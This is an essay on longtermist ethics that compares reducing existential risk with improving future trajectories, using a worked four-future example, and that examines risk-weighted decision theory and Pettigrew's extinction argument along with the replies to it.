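William MacAskill and Guive Assadi wrote *Beyond Existential Risk* to argue that the world does not meet this proviso. They begin by dividing the gain from an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The letter *x* marks the action and *b* the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*, and the gain is

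(*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

The term before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The other term is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

If we count only extinction as a catastrophe, the baseline in the earlier four-future example has *P* = 0.80 and *K* = 38.4 / 0.80 = 48. Action A, the defence against plagues, raises *P* to 0.90. It leaves *K* at 48 because we divided the freed probability among the surviving futures in their existing proportions. Its gain is (0.90 − 0.80) × 48 = 4.8, and all of it is existential impact. Action B, the improvement to institutions, leaves *P* at 0.80 and raises *K* to 56. Its gain is 0.80 × (56 − 48) = 6.4, and all of it is trajectory impact.

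If we also counted the lasting tyranny as a catastrophe, the formula would give 5.0 for A instead of 4.8. The 0.2 difference is the harm from the extra 0.01 chance of a tyranny valued at −20. The formula leaves out this harm because it treats every catastrophe as worth zero, so it should be used carefully where some catastrophes are much worse than extinction.

An action can also improve one part and worsen the other. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% worse at all later times. If the full value of the future is 1, its expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, a change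 of −0.04. Existential impact contributes +0.01 and trajectory impact −0.05. Someone who follows Maxipok would still have to support the world government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be a catastrophe.

In this example, forming a world government would be the better choice if the terrorists had more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. The case against it also depends on the 5% loss being permanent. If the government lasted only a thousand years out of many millions, the loss would be very small compared with the gain in safety.

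### Do likely futures fall into two groups?

MacAskill and Assadi give Bostrom's proviso a precise form, which they call *Dichotomy*. Under this assumption, intelligent life from Earth will almost certainly add either close to nothing or some very large amount of value to the future, and no action can shift much probability to any other outcome.

Changing one number in the four-future example shows why this would vindicate Maxipok. Mediocre survival, with a value of 20 and a probability of 0.40, breaks the pattern. If its value were 95, A would gain 8.55 and B only 0.4, and A also does more to prevent catastrophe. If its value were 5, B would gain 7.6 and A only 4.05. Mediocre survival would then be an existential catastrophe itself, because it would achieve only a twentieth of what was possible. B would therefore do more to prevent catastrophe, cutting its total probability from 0.68 to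 0.60, while A would cut it only to 0.64. Someone who follows Maxipok would choose correctly in both cases, and would go wrong only when futures of middling value have a good deal of probability or could gain it.

There are some serious reasons to believe Dichotomy, although it looks unlikely at first because a permanent world dictator could make the world anything from the worst possible place to the best.

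Perhaps any civilisation that gets far enough will end up close to the best possible one. A society that achieves even 1% of what is possible might keep learning what is right, and acting on it, until it reached 90%. One objection is that learning what is right doesn't make people do it. A dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments because they could change his mind.

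A better argument for convergence is that if future people are rich enough, they could devote nearly all of their resources to doing good, even if they only weakly prefer it. People tend to run out of things they want for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more. Imagine someone whose satisfaction from selfish spending equals the natural logarithm of the dollars spent, and who gets an extra millionth of a unit of satisfaction from each dollar spent on doing good. They would spend their first million dollars on themselves and everything after that on doing good. With a trillion dollars, they would spend 99.9999% of it on doing good, despite being very selfish by ordinary standards.

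However, not all selfish desires can be fully satisfied. Some people may want to live as long as physically possible, or to collect star systems. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but in a society where everyone wants this, people will never have enough. And people who do spend their fortunes on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

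One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the article's short summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that moral disagreements may shrink. People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, have a reason to pool their evidence, which should bring their opinions closer together. But someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows could share everything they know and still want different things. Convergence on a mistake would support Dichotomy almost as well as convergence on the truth, because it would also make the surviving futures alike. Either kind would require nearly everyone with power to care more about being right than about any particular cause, which seems a lot to expect.

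Dichotomy might also hold because there is a ceiling on how good a future can be. In the version MacAskill and Assadi discuss, a future's value depends only on total well-being, rising with it but never passing some limit. They describe a utopia of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, living in peace with a restored natural world. Hardly anyone would swap a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a utopia is near the ceiling, perhaps most futures in which humanity survives will be too.

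The ceiling would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving futures to come near it but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. Oddly, what we ought to do today would also depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared, because their well-being counts toward the ceiling. If the universe contains a great many other beings, everything humanity could add is a small step along the curve. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small step, so the ceiling would make little practical difference.

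Bad futures pose a worse problem for Maxipok, because badness doesn't appear to have a floor. A world of beings in excruciating pain seems about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many of them. Futures in which humanity survives could then range from excellent to unimaginably terrible. About 10²² star systems are within humanity's reach. If a utopia around one star is close to the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, and even a one in 10²² chance of it would make survival bad in expectation. The commenter who argued that moral disagreements may shrink also thinks there won't be vast numbers of miserable lives as long as people can end their own lives, except perhaps where someone creates suffering as a threat. But this assumes that the sufferers are free to choose, and prisoners, animals and digital minds under someone else's control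 might not be.

Finally, the best uses of resources may be vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources *valorium*. They ask whether likely uses outside the very best group, excluding harmful ones, produce on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best. If so, a civilisation either makes valorium or achieves almost nothing by comparison. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough to show this, because people can aim for rare arrangements. General Motors makes cars even though almost no possible arrangements of metal are cars.

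The evidence is thin, even if only pleasure and pain matter. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

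Our preferences also count against an enormous gap between the best experiences we know and the best possible. Suppose someone could have either ten years as good as the best moments of their life, or three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. The ten good years seem preferable, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experience is no more than a thousand times better than the best we know. But we may be unable to imagine that experience. Natural selection would have favored making agony easy to produce, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given this evidence.

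They also raise two objections that apply however those arguments turn out. One is that different groups may share the resources of space. If some make valorium and others don't, the value of the future could be any fraction of the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. A small shift in resources toward the groups that make valorium would then be valuable even if it prevented no catastrophe.

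The same commenter on the summary replies that a division among very many groups would have the opposite effect, because differences between them would average out. With a thousand independent groups, each with a 10% chance of using its resources well, the share that succeeded would almost always be between 8% and 12%, so the surviving futures would be alike. But Dichotomy also includes the claim that nobody can change how good those futures are, and anyone who could raise each group's chance from 10% to 11% would make the whole future a tenth better.

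The other objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. Someone who gives some credence to both a two-group picture and a spread-out one should expect a mixture, which puts some probability on futures of intermediate value. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the best futures are thousands of times better when Dichotomy is true, that case could dominate the decision even at a modest probability.

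But comparing amounts of value across moral theories is controversial, and on several natural methods the two-group theories don't have higher stakes. Where they do, it is hard to avoid favouring ever more extreme views. A view on which valorium is a thousand times better than the alternatives would outweigh one on which it is ten times better. A view on which it is a hundred thousand times better would outweigh both, unless we thought the thousandfold view at least a hundred times more likely, and we know too little to be that confident. The same argument then favours a view on which valorium is ten billion times better, and so on without end.

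Someone could defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. This doesn't quite work, even if we set aside the earlier arguments about lock-in. If everything except extinction fades, then tyrannies fade too, and the right rule would be to maximise the chance that civilisation survives in some form. That rule is narrower than Maxipok because it doesn't rule out an AI killing everyone and building its own civilisation, even though Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk.

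### A rule of thumb with exceptions

Bostrom called Maxipok only a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes this point in forum posts collected as *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He thinks it is a mistake to call a heuristic false rather than ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might adopt. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter claim, that in the most important decisions any action with nearly the best overall impact also has close to the best existential impact. They suggest 90% and 88% of the maximum as example thresholds. Action B is a clear counterexample to this claim because it has the best overall impact in the table and no existential impact, but it doesn't show which rule people should use instead.

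Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He thinks most changes that could become permanent and predictably lead away from the best futures would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such changes would be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them. On this view, the strong world government, with its permanent loss of only 5%, is possible but unusual. The disagreement is then about how often permanent mistakes are small, and the abstract arguments about value can't settle that.

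MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on *grand challenges*, events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Examples include the legal rights of digital beings and the rules for claiming resources in space. Sometimes it may be best to delay, by putting an expiry date on a major treaty or temporarily banning claims in space. Anyone using this standard must estimate *K* as well as *P*, which is Bostrom's "more complicated calculation". The standard may also be harder to agree on. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent.

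### Are better futures too hard to aim at?

Even if better futures matter as much as safer ones, people may not know how to bring them about. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that researchers already know the most plausible causes of extinction and have at least some ways to make them less likely, if only by not creating the dangers. The futures that could follow survival are open-ended, and few people have studied them. Most attempts to improve them might help in some futures and do harm in others, and we don't know which of those futures are more probable. We can also learn little from history, because nobody has successfully guided a complex civilisation for thousands of years.

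In the four-future example, removing all extinction risk would gain 0.20 × 48 = 9.6, while making every surviving future a flourishing one would gain 0.80 × 52 = 41.6, about 4.3 times as much. Safety is still the better use of an hour of work if the share of extinction risk that hour could remove is more than 4.3 times the share of the shortfall in surviving futures it could remove. Manheim could easily be right about that.

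The people who replied to him were less pessimistic. One listed the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas as improvements that people planned and achieved, mostly by changing the laws and customs of their own time. These examples are good evidence that people can improve society on purpose, though they cover at most a few centuries. Another reply argued that anyone who thinks survival is astronomically valuable must have some idea of what the survivors will do, and that we can probably change some of the things that affect what they do. Manheim answered that a person can want to prevent extinction without any such idea, and without caring about the very distant future. That is true, but such a person is no longer claiming that preventing extinction is the best way to improve the far future.

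People who know what the dangers are don't always know how to reduce them, either. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complains that nobody knows whether slowing AI development would be safer than pressing on in the hope that careful developers solve the problem before reckless ones cause a disaster. Some measures against extinction, such as watching for new diseases, would fairly clearly help. So would preventing a permanent dictatorship, which mainly affects how good survival would be.

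### Is survival good?

So far we have assumed that *K* is positive, which means that the average surviving future is better than extinction. Some people doubt this. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor 2016, Center on Long-Term Risk) compares reducing extinction risk to buying more tickets in a lottery where some tickets contain astronomical suffering. Buying more is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the lowest ratio you would accept.

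If we read the positive values in the four-future example as happiness and the negative ones as suffering, the baseline contains 40 units of expected happiness and 1.6 of suffering, a ratio of 25 to 1. Someone who thinks one unit of suffering cancels out 25 units of happiness would see no gain from A, and someone who gives suffering even more weight would see a loss, because A makes tyranny slightly more likely. Both would still value B at 6.4, but they would most favor an action that made tyranny less likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that removing the worst possible futures raises the average value of the rest, whether or not you want more of them. People who disagree about extinction can therefore agree on making the worst futures less likely.

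Suffering-focused views do not imply that people should want to make extinction more likely, and those who hold them generally reject the idea firmly. Trying to do so would be an attack on what nearly everyone else cares about, and it could involve violence, which most of them rule out regardless of the expected consequences. It would also cause conflict and polarisation, which make terrible futures more likely. Anyone who admits that their view of suffering might be mistaken has a further reason not to do something irreversible. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* concludes that reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be a promising project on such views, but recommends taking moral uncertainty and cooperation with other value systems into account. The Center on Long-Term Risk goes further and asks people with these views to cooperate closely with those who work to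 prevent extinction.

Others think survival is probably good despite the suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that a future with humanity could be worse than one without it, but expect that preventing extinction would improve the long-term future on average. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* replies that this depends on how humanity would die out. If most wild animals have bad lives, a catastrophe that killed only humans would leave the animals' suffering in place and remove the one species that might someday relieve it.

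Person-affecting views raise a different doubt. They hold that an outcome can be better or worse only for particular people, and that never existing isn't bad for anyone. Sudden extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill about eight billion people. Cutting its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million people in expectation, which is a very strong reason to do so. But if we include the future lives, which Bostrom puts at 10¹⁶ or more, the same cut would be worth more than a million times as much. Person-affecting views exclude those lives, so they treat preventing extinction as one of several ways to save people who are alive now.

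Improving the far future may not count for much on these views either. Almost any large reform changes who is born, so the flourishing futures that B makes more likely would mostly contain different people from the mediocre ones. On a narrow person-affecting view, B has made nobody in the far future better off. Wider versions allow comparisons between different people. If Alice would have a better life than Bob, it is better that she exists than that he does, though it may be no better for one of them to exist than for neither to. Someone who holds a wider view should therefore prefer trajectory impact. They have good reason to care how well the far future goes if there is one, but little reason to care whether there is one, beyond the interests of people alive today.

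Many people are also drawn to the *Asymmetry*, which Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. This view can seem to make extinction desirable, because any long future will contain some miserable lives, and nothing can outweigh them if happy lives never count in its favour. The same reasoning would forbid having children, since any child might turn out to be miserable. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on his earlier paper arguing that the Asymmetry does not support the conclusion that extinction is desirable. Someone can believe that happy lives can make up for miserable ones without believing that anyone has a duty to create happy ones.

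### Which world gets saved?

Someone who is sure that the average future is good still can't assume that every world saved from extinction will have an average future. Trammell asks what we should expect of a world that would have destroyed itself without our intervention. He considers two hypotheses about human psychology. One is that violence will keep declining until people live in permanent peace. The other is that some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and keep causing wars and mass torture.

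Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peaceful hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 and leads to a future worth 100, and the violent one has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a future worth −50. The expected value of survival is 55, so survival looks good. An asteroid that has a 10% chance of killing everyone is equally dangerous on both hypotheses. Deflecting it adds 0.07 to the probability of the peaceful future and 0.03 to that of the violent one, which raises the expected value by 5.5. Now suppose that nuclear war has a 1% chance of ending humanity if people are peaceful and a 30% chance if they are violent. Preventing it adds 0.007 to the probability of the peaceful future and 0.09 to that of the violent one. The probability of survival rises by almost as much as it does with the asteroid, but the expected value falls by 3.8.

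The estimate for action A in the four-future example has the same weakness, because we divided the 0.10 of probability it frees in proportion. If the rescued worlds were unusually prone to tyranny, 0.05 might go to tyranny, 0.04 to mediocre survival and 0.01 to flourishing. A would then gain only 0.8. Its existential impact would still be 4.8, but *K* would fall from 48 to about 43.6, giving a trajectory impact of −4.0. Counting only the lives saved would therefore overestimate A sixfold.

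The effect is probably weaker than these numbers imply. A nuclear war could start by accident, in which case it would be little evidence of how violent people are. Even a deliberate war might depend on one leader or one bad situation, and behaviour that depends on circumstances can change over the following centuries. Trammell accepts that much of the work against nuclear war also prevents accidents, and that such work may in the end differ little from deflecting asteroids. One reader who often uses this kind of reasoning doubts that it has ever led to a useful conclusion, because the necessary estimates are so uncertain.

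We have some reason to prefer ways of reducing extinction risk that also improve the society that survives. A shelter or a missile defence can save a cruel society as easily as a kind one. Teaching people to care about a wider range of others may also make war less likely, but only if they do come to care more, which would itself make their society better.

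## What makes one distribution of futures better than another?

Two people can agree on how likely and how good each future is and still disagree about which of two distributions is better. In the four-future example, action B is easy to compare with the baseline because it only moves probability from mediocre survival to flourishing. Anyone who thinks flourishing is better should prefer B, whatever they think about risk. Action A is harder to judge because it makes extinction less likely but tyranny more likely. To decide whether A is better than the baseline or better than B, we need a rule for weighing gains in one part of a distribution against losses in another.

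### Expected value and tiny probabilities

Expected value treats each 0.01 of probability alike, wherever in the distribution it comes from. This makes it simple to use, but it also means that a large enough value can make up for any probability, however small. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates this with two donations. Buying mosquito nets has a 90% chance of saving ten children who will each live another 70 years, so it adds 630 expected years of life. Giving the same money to a fund that works against extinction lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million billion. Humanity could last a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time, so this donation adds at least 9,000 expected years, and expected value favours it even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

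One objection is that nobody could measure an effect as small as one in a million billion. If the true effect were a hundredth of that, the second donation would add only 90 years, and the nets would add more. But a defender of expected value can answer that we should average over the possible effects, and that the larger ones contribute most to the average. Someone who gives Pettigrew's figure only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no effect, still gets an expected 900 years.

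We could instead ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion, but then we would miss small effects that add up. If a million donors each lowered the risk by one in a million billion, together they would lower it by one in a billion. We would value their combined donations highly but each single donation at nothing. An upper bound on value would also stop vast futures from dominating, but it has the difficulties we described when discussing Maxipok.

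### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

It may be a mistake to be indifferent to risk. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew likewise says that a rational person may choose either two units of value for certain or an even chance of five or nothing.

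The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits such choices, *risk-weighted expected utility*. Arrange the possible outcomes of an action from worst to best, with values *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of the action is

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(P(at least *u*₂)) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(P(at least *u*ₙ)) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

You start with the value of the worst outcome, since you are certain to do at least that well. Then you add each step up in value, multiplied by a weight that depends on your probability of getting at least that far. The function *r* turns that probability into the weight. It rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, and its shape represents your attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², steps you are unlikely to reach count for much less, so you are risk-averse.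 With this function, Sheila values the second reserve at 0.5² × 100 = 25 and goes to the first.

Squaring gives the worse half of the possible outcomes three times as much weight as the better half. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak suggests five times as much weight is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Squaring is therefore quite cautious, but not extreme by her standard.

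Now suppose that the tyranny in the four-future example is far worse than we assumed, with a value of −400 instead of −20. The baseline has an expected value of −32 + 0 + 8 + 32 = 8. For the risk-weighted value, the probability of doing at least as well as extinction is 0.92, at least as well as mediocre survival 0.72, and at least as well as flourishing 0.32. Squaring these gives

−400 + (0.92² × 400) + (0.72² × 20) + (0.32² × 80) = −400 + 338.56 + 10.37 + 8.19 = −42.88

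| Tyranny valued at −400 | Baseline | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Risk-weighted value, *r*(*x*) = *x*² | −42.9 | −45.3 | −38.3 |

Certain extinction has a value of 0 under either rule, so it is worse than the baseline by expected value but better by risk-weighted value. Action A is also worse than doing nothing by risk-weighted value, so someone using these weights would refuse to halve the risk of extinction even if doing so required no sacrifice, though they would still choose B over doing nothing.

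These results depend heavily on how bad the tyranny is. If its value were −100, as bad as flourishing is good, the risk-weighted value of the baseline would be 3.2 and survival would be better than extinction. The tyranny's value must be between about −121 and −500 for the two rules to disagree about whether the baseline is better than certain extinction.

Even when certain extinction is better than the baseline, a little more extinction risk may not be an improvement. With tyranny at −200, the baseline has a risk-weighted value of −12.2, and action A raises it to −10.9. Squaring makes each further increase in the probability of a good outcome worth more than the last, so a person can prefer certain extinction to their actual prospects and still have reason to make extinction less likely. This can't happen with expected value, which changes at a constant rate as we move probability between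 extinction and survival.

Risk aversion also solves only part of the problem of tiny probabilities. Suppose you have nothing and someone offers you a one in a million billion chance of ten billion billion happy years. Squaring that probability makes the offer practically worthless. Now suppose humanity already has an 80% chance of surviving, extinction is the worst possible outcome, and a donation raises the chance of survival by one in a million billion. Squaring the chance of survival makes the donation worth 1.6 times its expected value, because the donation acts as insurance against the worst outcome, and risk-averse people value insurance.

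Buchak's own conclusions fit this pattern. Pettigrew reports that she argued in a 2019 lecture that people with a fixed sum to spend should give priority to preventing extinction, then to improving the health of people alive today, and then to making a wonderful far future more likely. Pettigrew reaches a very different conclusion because he includes a future that is much worse than extinction.

### Pettigrew's argument

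Pettigrew addresses people who want to do as much good as possible and who measure good by the total of human pleasure minus pain. His argument has four premises:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends when you apply it with some attitudes of your own and some that morality requires.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. You should use your own reasonable degrees of belief and your own attitude to risk, but you should value each future by how good it is impartially.
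4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who does this will rank making human extinction slightly more likely above doing nothing, and doing nothing above working for a long and happy future.

The conclusion is that moderately risk-averse people morally ought to work towards extinction, but Pettigrew does not endorse it. In the first draft, he hoped the argument contained a mistake but was not satisfied that he had found one. He revises the model in Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (final version published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024), where he is agnostic about what to conclude. He expects many readers to take the argument as a reason to reject the ethical theory it starts from.

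The revised model supports the fourth premise with numbers. It measures value in years of extremely happy human life. A long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in 100,000. A long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in ten million. Extinction within a century is worth close to zero and has a probability of one in a hundred. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth 10¹¹. The model then adds two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. Each charity changes the probabilities of the other futures in proportion.

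Measured by expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units. Pettigrew then uses *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which is milder than squaring. Someone with this attitude to risk would be about equally happy with 35 birds for certain and an even chance of 100. The long miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in ten million, 50% more than its probability. The weight of the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one. With these weights, the Happy Future Fund makes things worse by about nine million units.

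The long happy future loses so much weight because Pettigrew assumed it was very improbable. Suppose it had a probability of one in ten, and the long miserable future one in a thousand. Happiness would still be a hundred times as likely as misery, as in Pettigrew's model, but with the same attitude to risk it would get about 21 times as much weight as misery. The Happy Future Fund would then win easily. The fourth premise therefore depends on very good futures being extremely unlikely, as well as on moderate risk aversion and a small chance of something terrible.

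Pettigrew's first draft also made the questionable assumption that the Quiet End Foundation would lower the probabilities of the long happy and long miserable futures by equal amounts. Since the miserable future was a thousand times less likely, its probability fell by a fifth, while that of the happy future fell by only one part in 5,000. The proportional changes in the revised model are a fairer test.

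Even in the revised model, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of long misery by only about one in a trillion. It raises the probability that humanity dies out within a century by one in 100,000, which is ten million times as much. So the argument, like the one for the extinction-prevention fund, relies on a tiny probability of an enormous value, though here the value is negative. Anyone who distrusts that kind of reasoning in one case should distrust it in both.

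The first premise is also open to doubt. Many people think it would be wrong to work for the end of humanity, whatever the result of the calculation. Pettigrew replies that most moral theories allow enormous stakes to override ordinary rights and duties. This is much easier to believe when an act would prevent an otherwise likely disaster than when it would reduce a remote risk by one in a trillion.

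### Is Sheila right to play safe?

The case for risk-weighted expected utility relies partly on choices like Sheila's, which other theories can also explain. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *longtermism risk and extinction* suggests that Sheila would bitterly regret seeing no birds when she could have seen 49. If we count that regret as part of the outcome, the safe reserve may also have the higher expected value. Regret could easily outweigh a difference of one bird, but it would hardly matter beside a billion years of happiness or misery. If Sheila's choice seems sensible because of regret, we can learn little from it about how to rank distributions of futures.

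Risk-averse people can also make a series of choices that is certain to leave them with less. Suppose Sheila makes another trip the next day, when she can choose between seeing 49 new species for certain and visiting a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. At the first day's risky reserve, she sees 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. She is certain to see 100 species if she takes the risk on both days, but only 98 if she plays safe on both.

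Pettigrew answers that if Sheila knows about both trips in advance, she will consider them together and take both risks. If she doesn't know, she isn't irrational, because people who maximise expected utility can also accept a losing pair of bets when their beliefs change in between. This defence is reasonable, but it requires a risk-averse person to consider all their choices together. People steering the future usually can't, because nobody knows what choices others will face over the next thousand years.

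### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The argument so far applies only to risk-averse people. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by changing the third premise. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch. They all value the summit and fear injury equally, but five would take the risk and three would not. The leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when our choices might harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people today are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. On this version of the argument, even someone who likes taking risks might have to favour extinction.

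*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024), a reply in the same issue of *The Monist*, offers a simpler explanation of the climbing case: the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is.

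They also describe a choice between two policies that affect only Ann and Bob. Under the first policy, Ann gets a small benefit for certain and Bob has a 1% chance of a large one. Under the second, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, and Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit. If both are risk-averse in a way that Buchak's theory allows, each can prefer what they get from the first policy. But we can match up the chances so that, in every possible case, the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. A policymaker who cares only about how good the outcome is, and doesn't favour either person, should therefore be indifferent between the policies.

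Mogensen uses a similar case to argue that respecting people's attitudes to risk is incompatible with judging actions purely by how good their outcomes are. This is a problem for the extended argument, which is meant to persuade people who judge actions in that way.

Future people make the problem worse, because our choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born in the parent's settled thirties would be a different person, who would have a reliably satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk recommends the other choice, so the parent is wrong either way.

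We might try to avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it, but that can favor an option that is worse however things turn out. Suppose the parent is choosing where to live, and a child would grow up cautious in the suburbs but adventurous in the city. The chances of life going well or badly would be the same in both places, but either outcome would be slightly worse in the city. The adventurous child would still value their prospects more highly than the cautious child would value theirs, so the parent would have to choose the city.

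Mogensen adds that it makes no sense to ask how good a whole gamble is for someone who exists in only some of its possible outcomes. Nearly everyone in the far future is in this position. These objections seriously weaken the claim that everybody must be cautious on behalf of future people, but they don't affect someone who is risk-averse on their own account.

### Would hastening extinction reduce the worst risk?

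Even a very risk-averse person who mainly wants to avoid a long miserable future has better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that such a person could work directly against whatever would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever your attitude to risk, moving a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good or middling one is better than moving it to extinction. In the four-future example with tyranny at −400, moving 0.04 of probability from tyranny to extinction raises the risk-weighted value from −42.9 to −12.8, while moving it to mediocre survival raises the value to −11.6.

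They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction. A voluntary movement would need everyone to take part, and people want children. The remaining ways of making extinction more likely, such as war, could leave survivors in a worse world, raising the probability of the future a risk-averse person most wants to avoid. This reply is the most convincing, because it works even if risk-weighted expected utility is correct and cautious attitudes should prevail. Pettigrew's fourth premise compares only three options, and none of them is a charity that works specifically against the long miserable future.

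Another of their examples casts doubt on the theory itself. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisation always leads to utopia, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance that it always leads to dystopia, worth −100. If we square the probability of utopia, civilisation on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse person would rather have no civilisation there. Humanity can go extinct now and let civilisation develop on another planet, or wait to see whether it can reach that planet and prevent civilisation there too. The technology needed to do this has an even chance of working. Going extinct now is worth −2, because civilisation still develops on the other planet.

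Waiting has an even chance of preventing that gamble, an outcome worth 0, and otherwise changes nothing. The theory values waiting at −15.5, because the new middle outcome takes more weight away from utopia than from dystopia. We would expect a value between −2 and 0. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is enough reason to give up the theory. It is at least a serious drawback in a rule for steering the future, since following the rule can mean turning down a useful ability that people could have without giving anything up.

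### Reaching an acceptable future before disaster

Another approach is to divide futures into acceptable and unacceptable ones and maximise the probability of an acceptable one. Control engineers study this as a *reach-avoid* problem, for example when one spacecraft has to dock with another without hitting it. The system moves partly at random, and a controller tries to steer it into a set of target states while keeping it out of a set of states to avoid. Sivaramakrishnan, Sivaramakrishnan and Oishi (2023), in *Stochastic Reachability of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Probability Measures*, describe the standard task as finding the starting states from which a controller can do this with at least some required probability.

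Humanity can't choose its starting state, but it can use the same mathematics to choose a policy. Let *h*(*s*) be the best achievable probability of reaching the target first, starting from state *s*. It equals 1 in the target set and 0 at extinction. In every other state,

*h*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *h*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over the states *s*′ that might come next. In words, you take the action that leads to the best average chance of success from wherever you land. If there is a deadline, you can calculate *h* by starting at the end and working backwards.

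Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious policy gives humanity a 1% chance of extinction each century and a 2% chance of reaching an acceptable state. The policy eventually succeeds with probability 2/3. A bolder policy has a 3% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of success each century, so it eventually succeeds with probability 10/13, or about 77%. The bolder policy is better, even though each century carries three times the extinction risk, because humanity spends less time in danger.

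Speed has no value in itself under this rule, however. A policy with a 0.01% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of success per century would be better still, at 91%, although it would take about 900 centuries on average. Whether people live well or miserably during those centuries doesn't affect the ranking.

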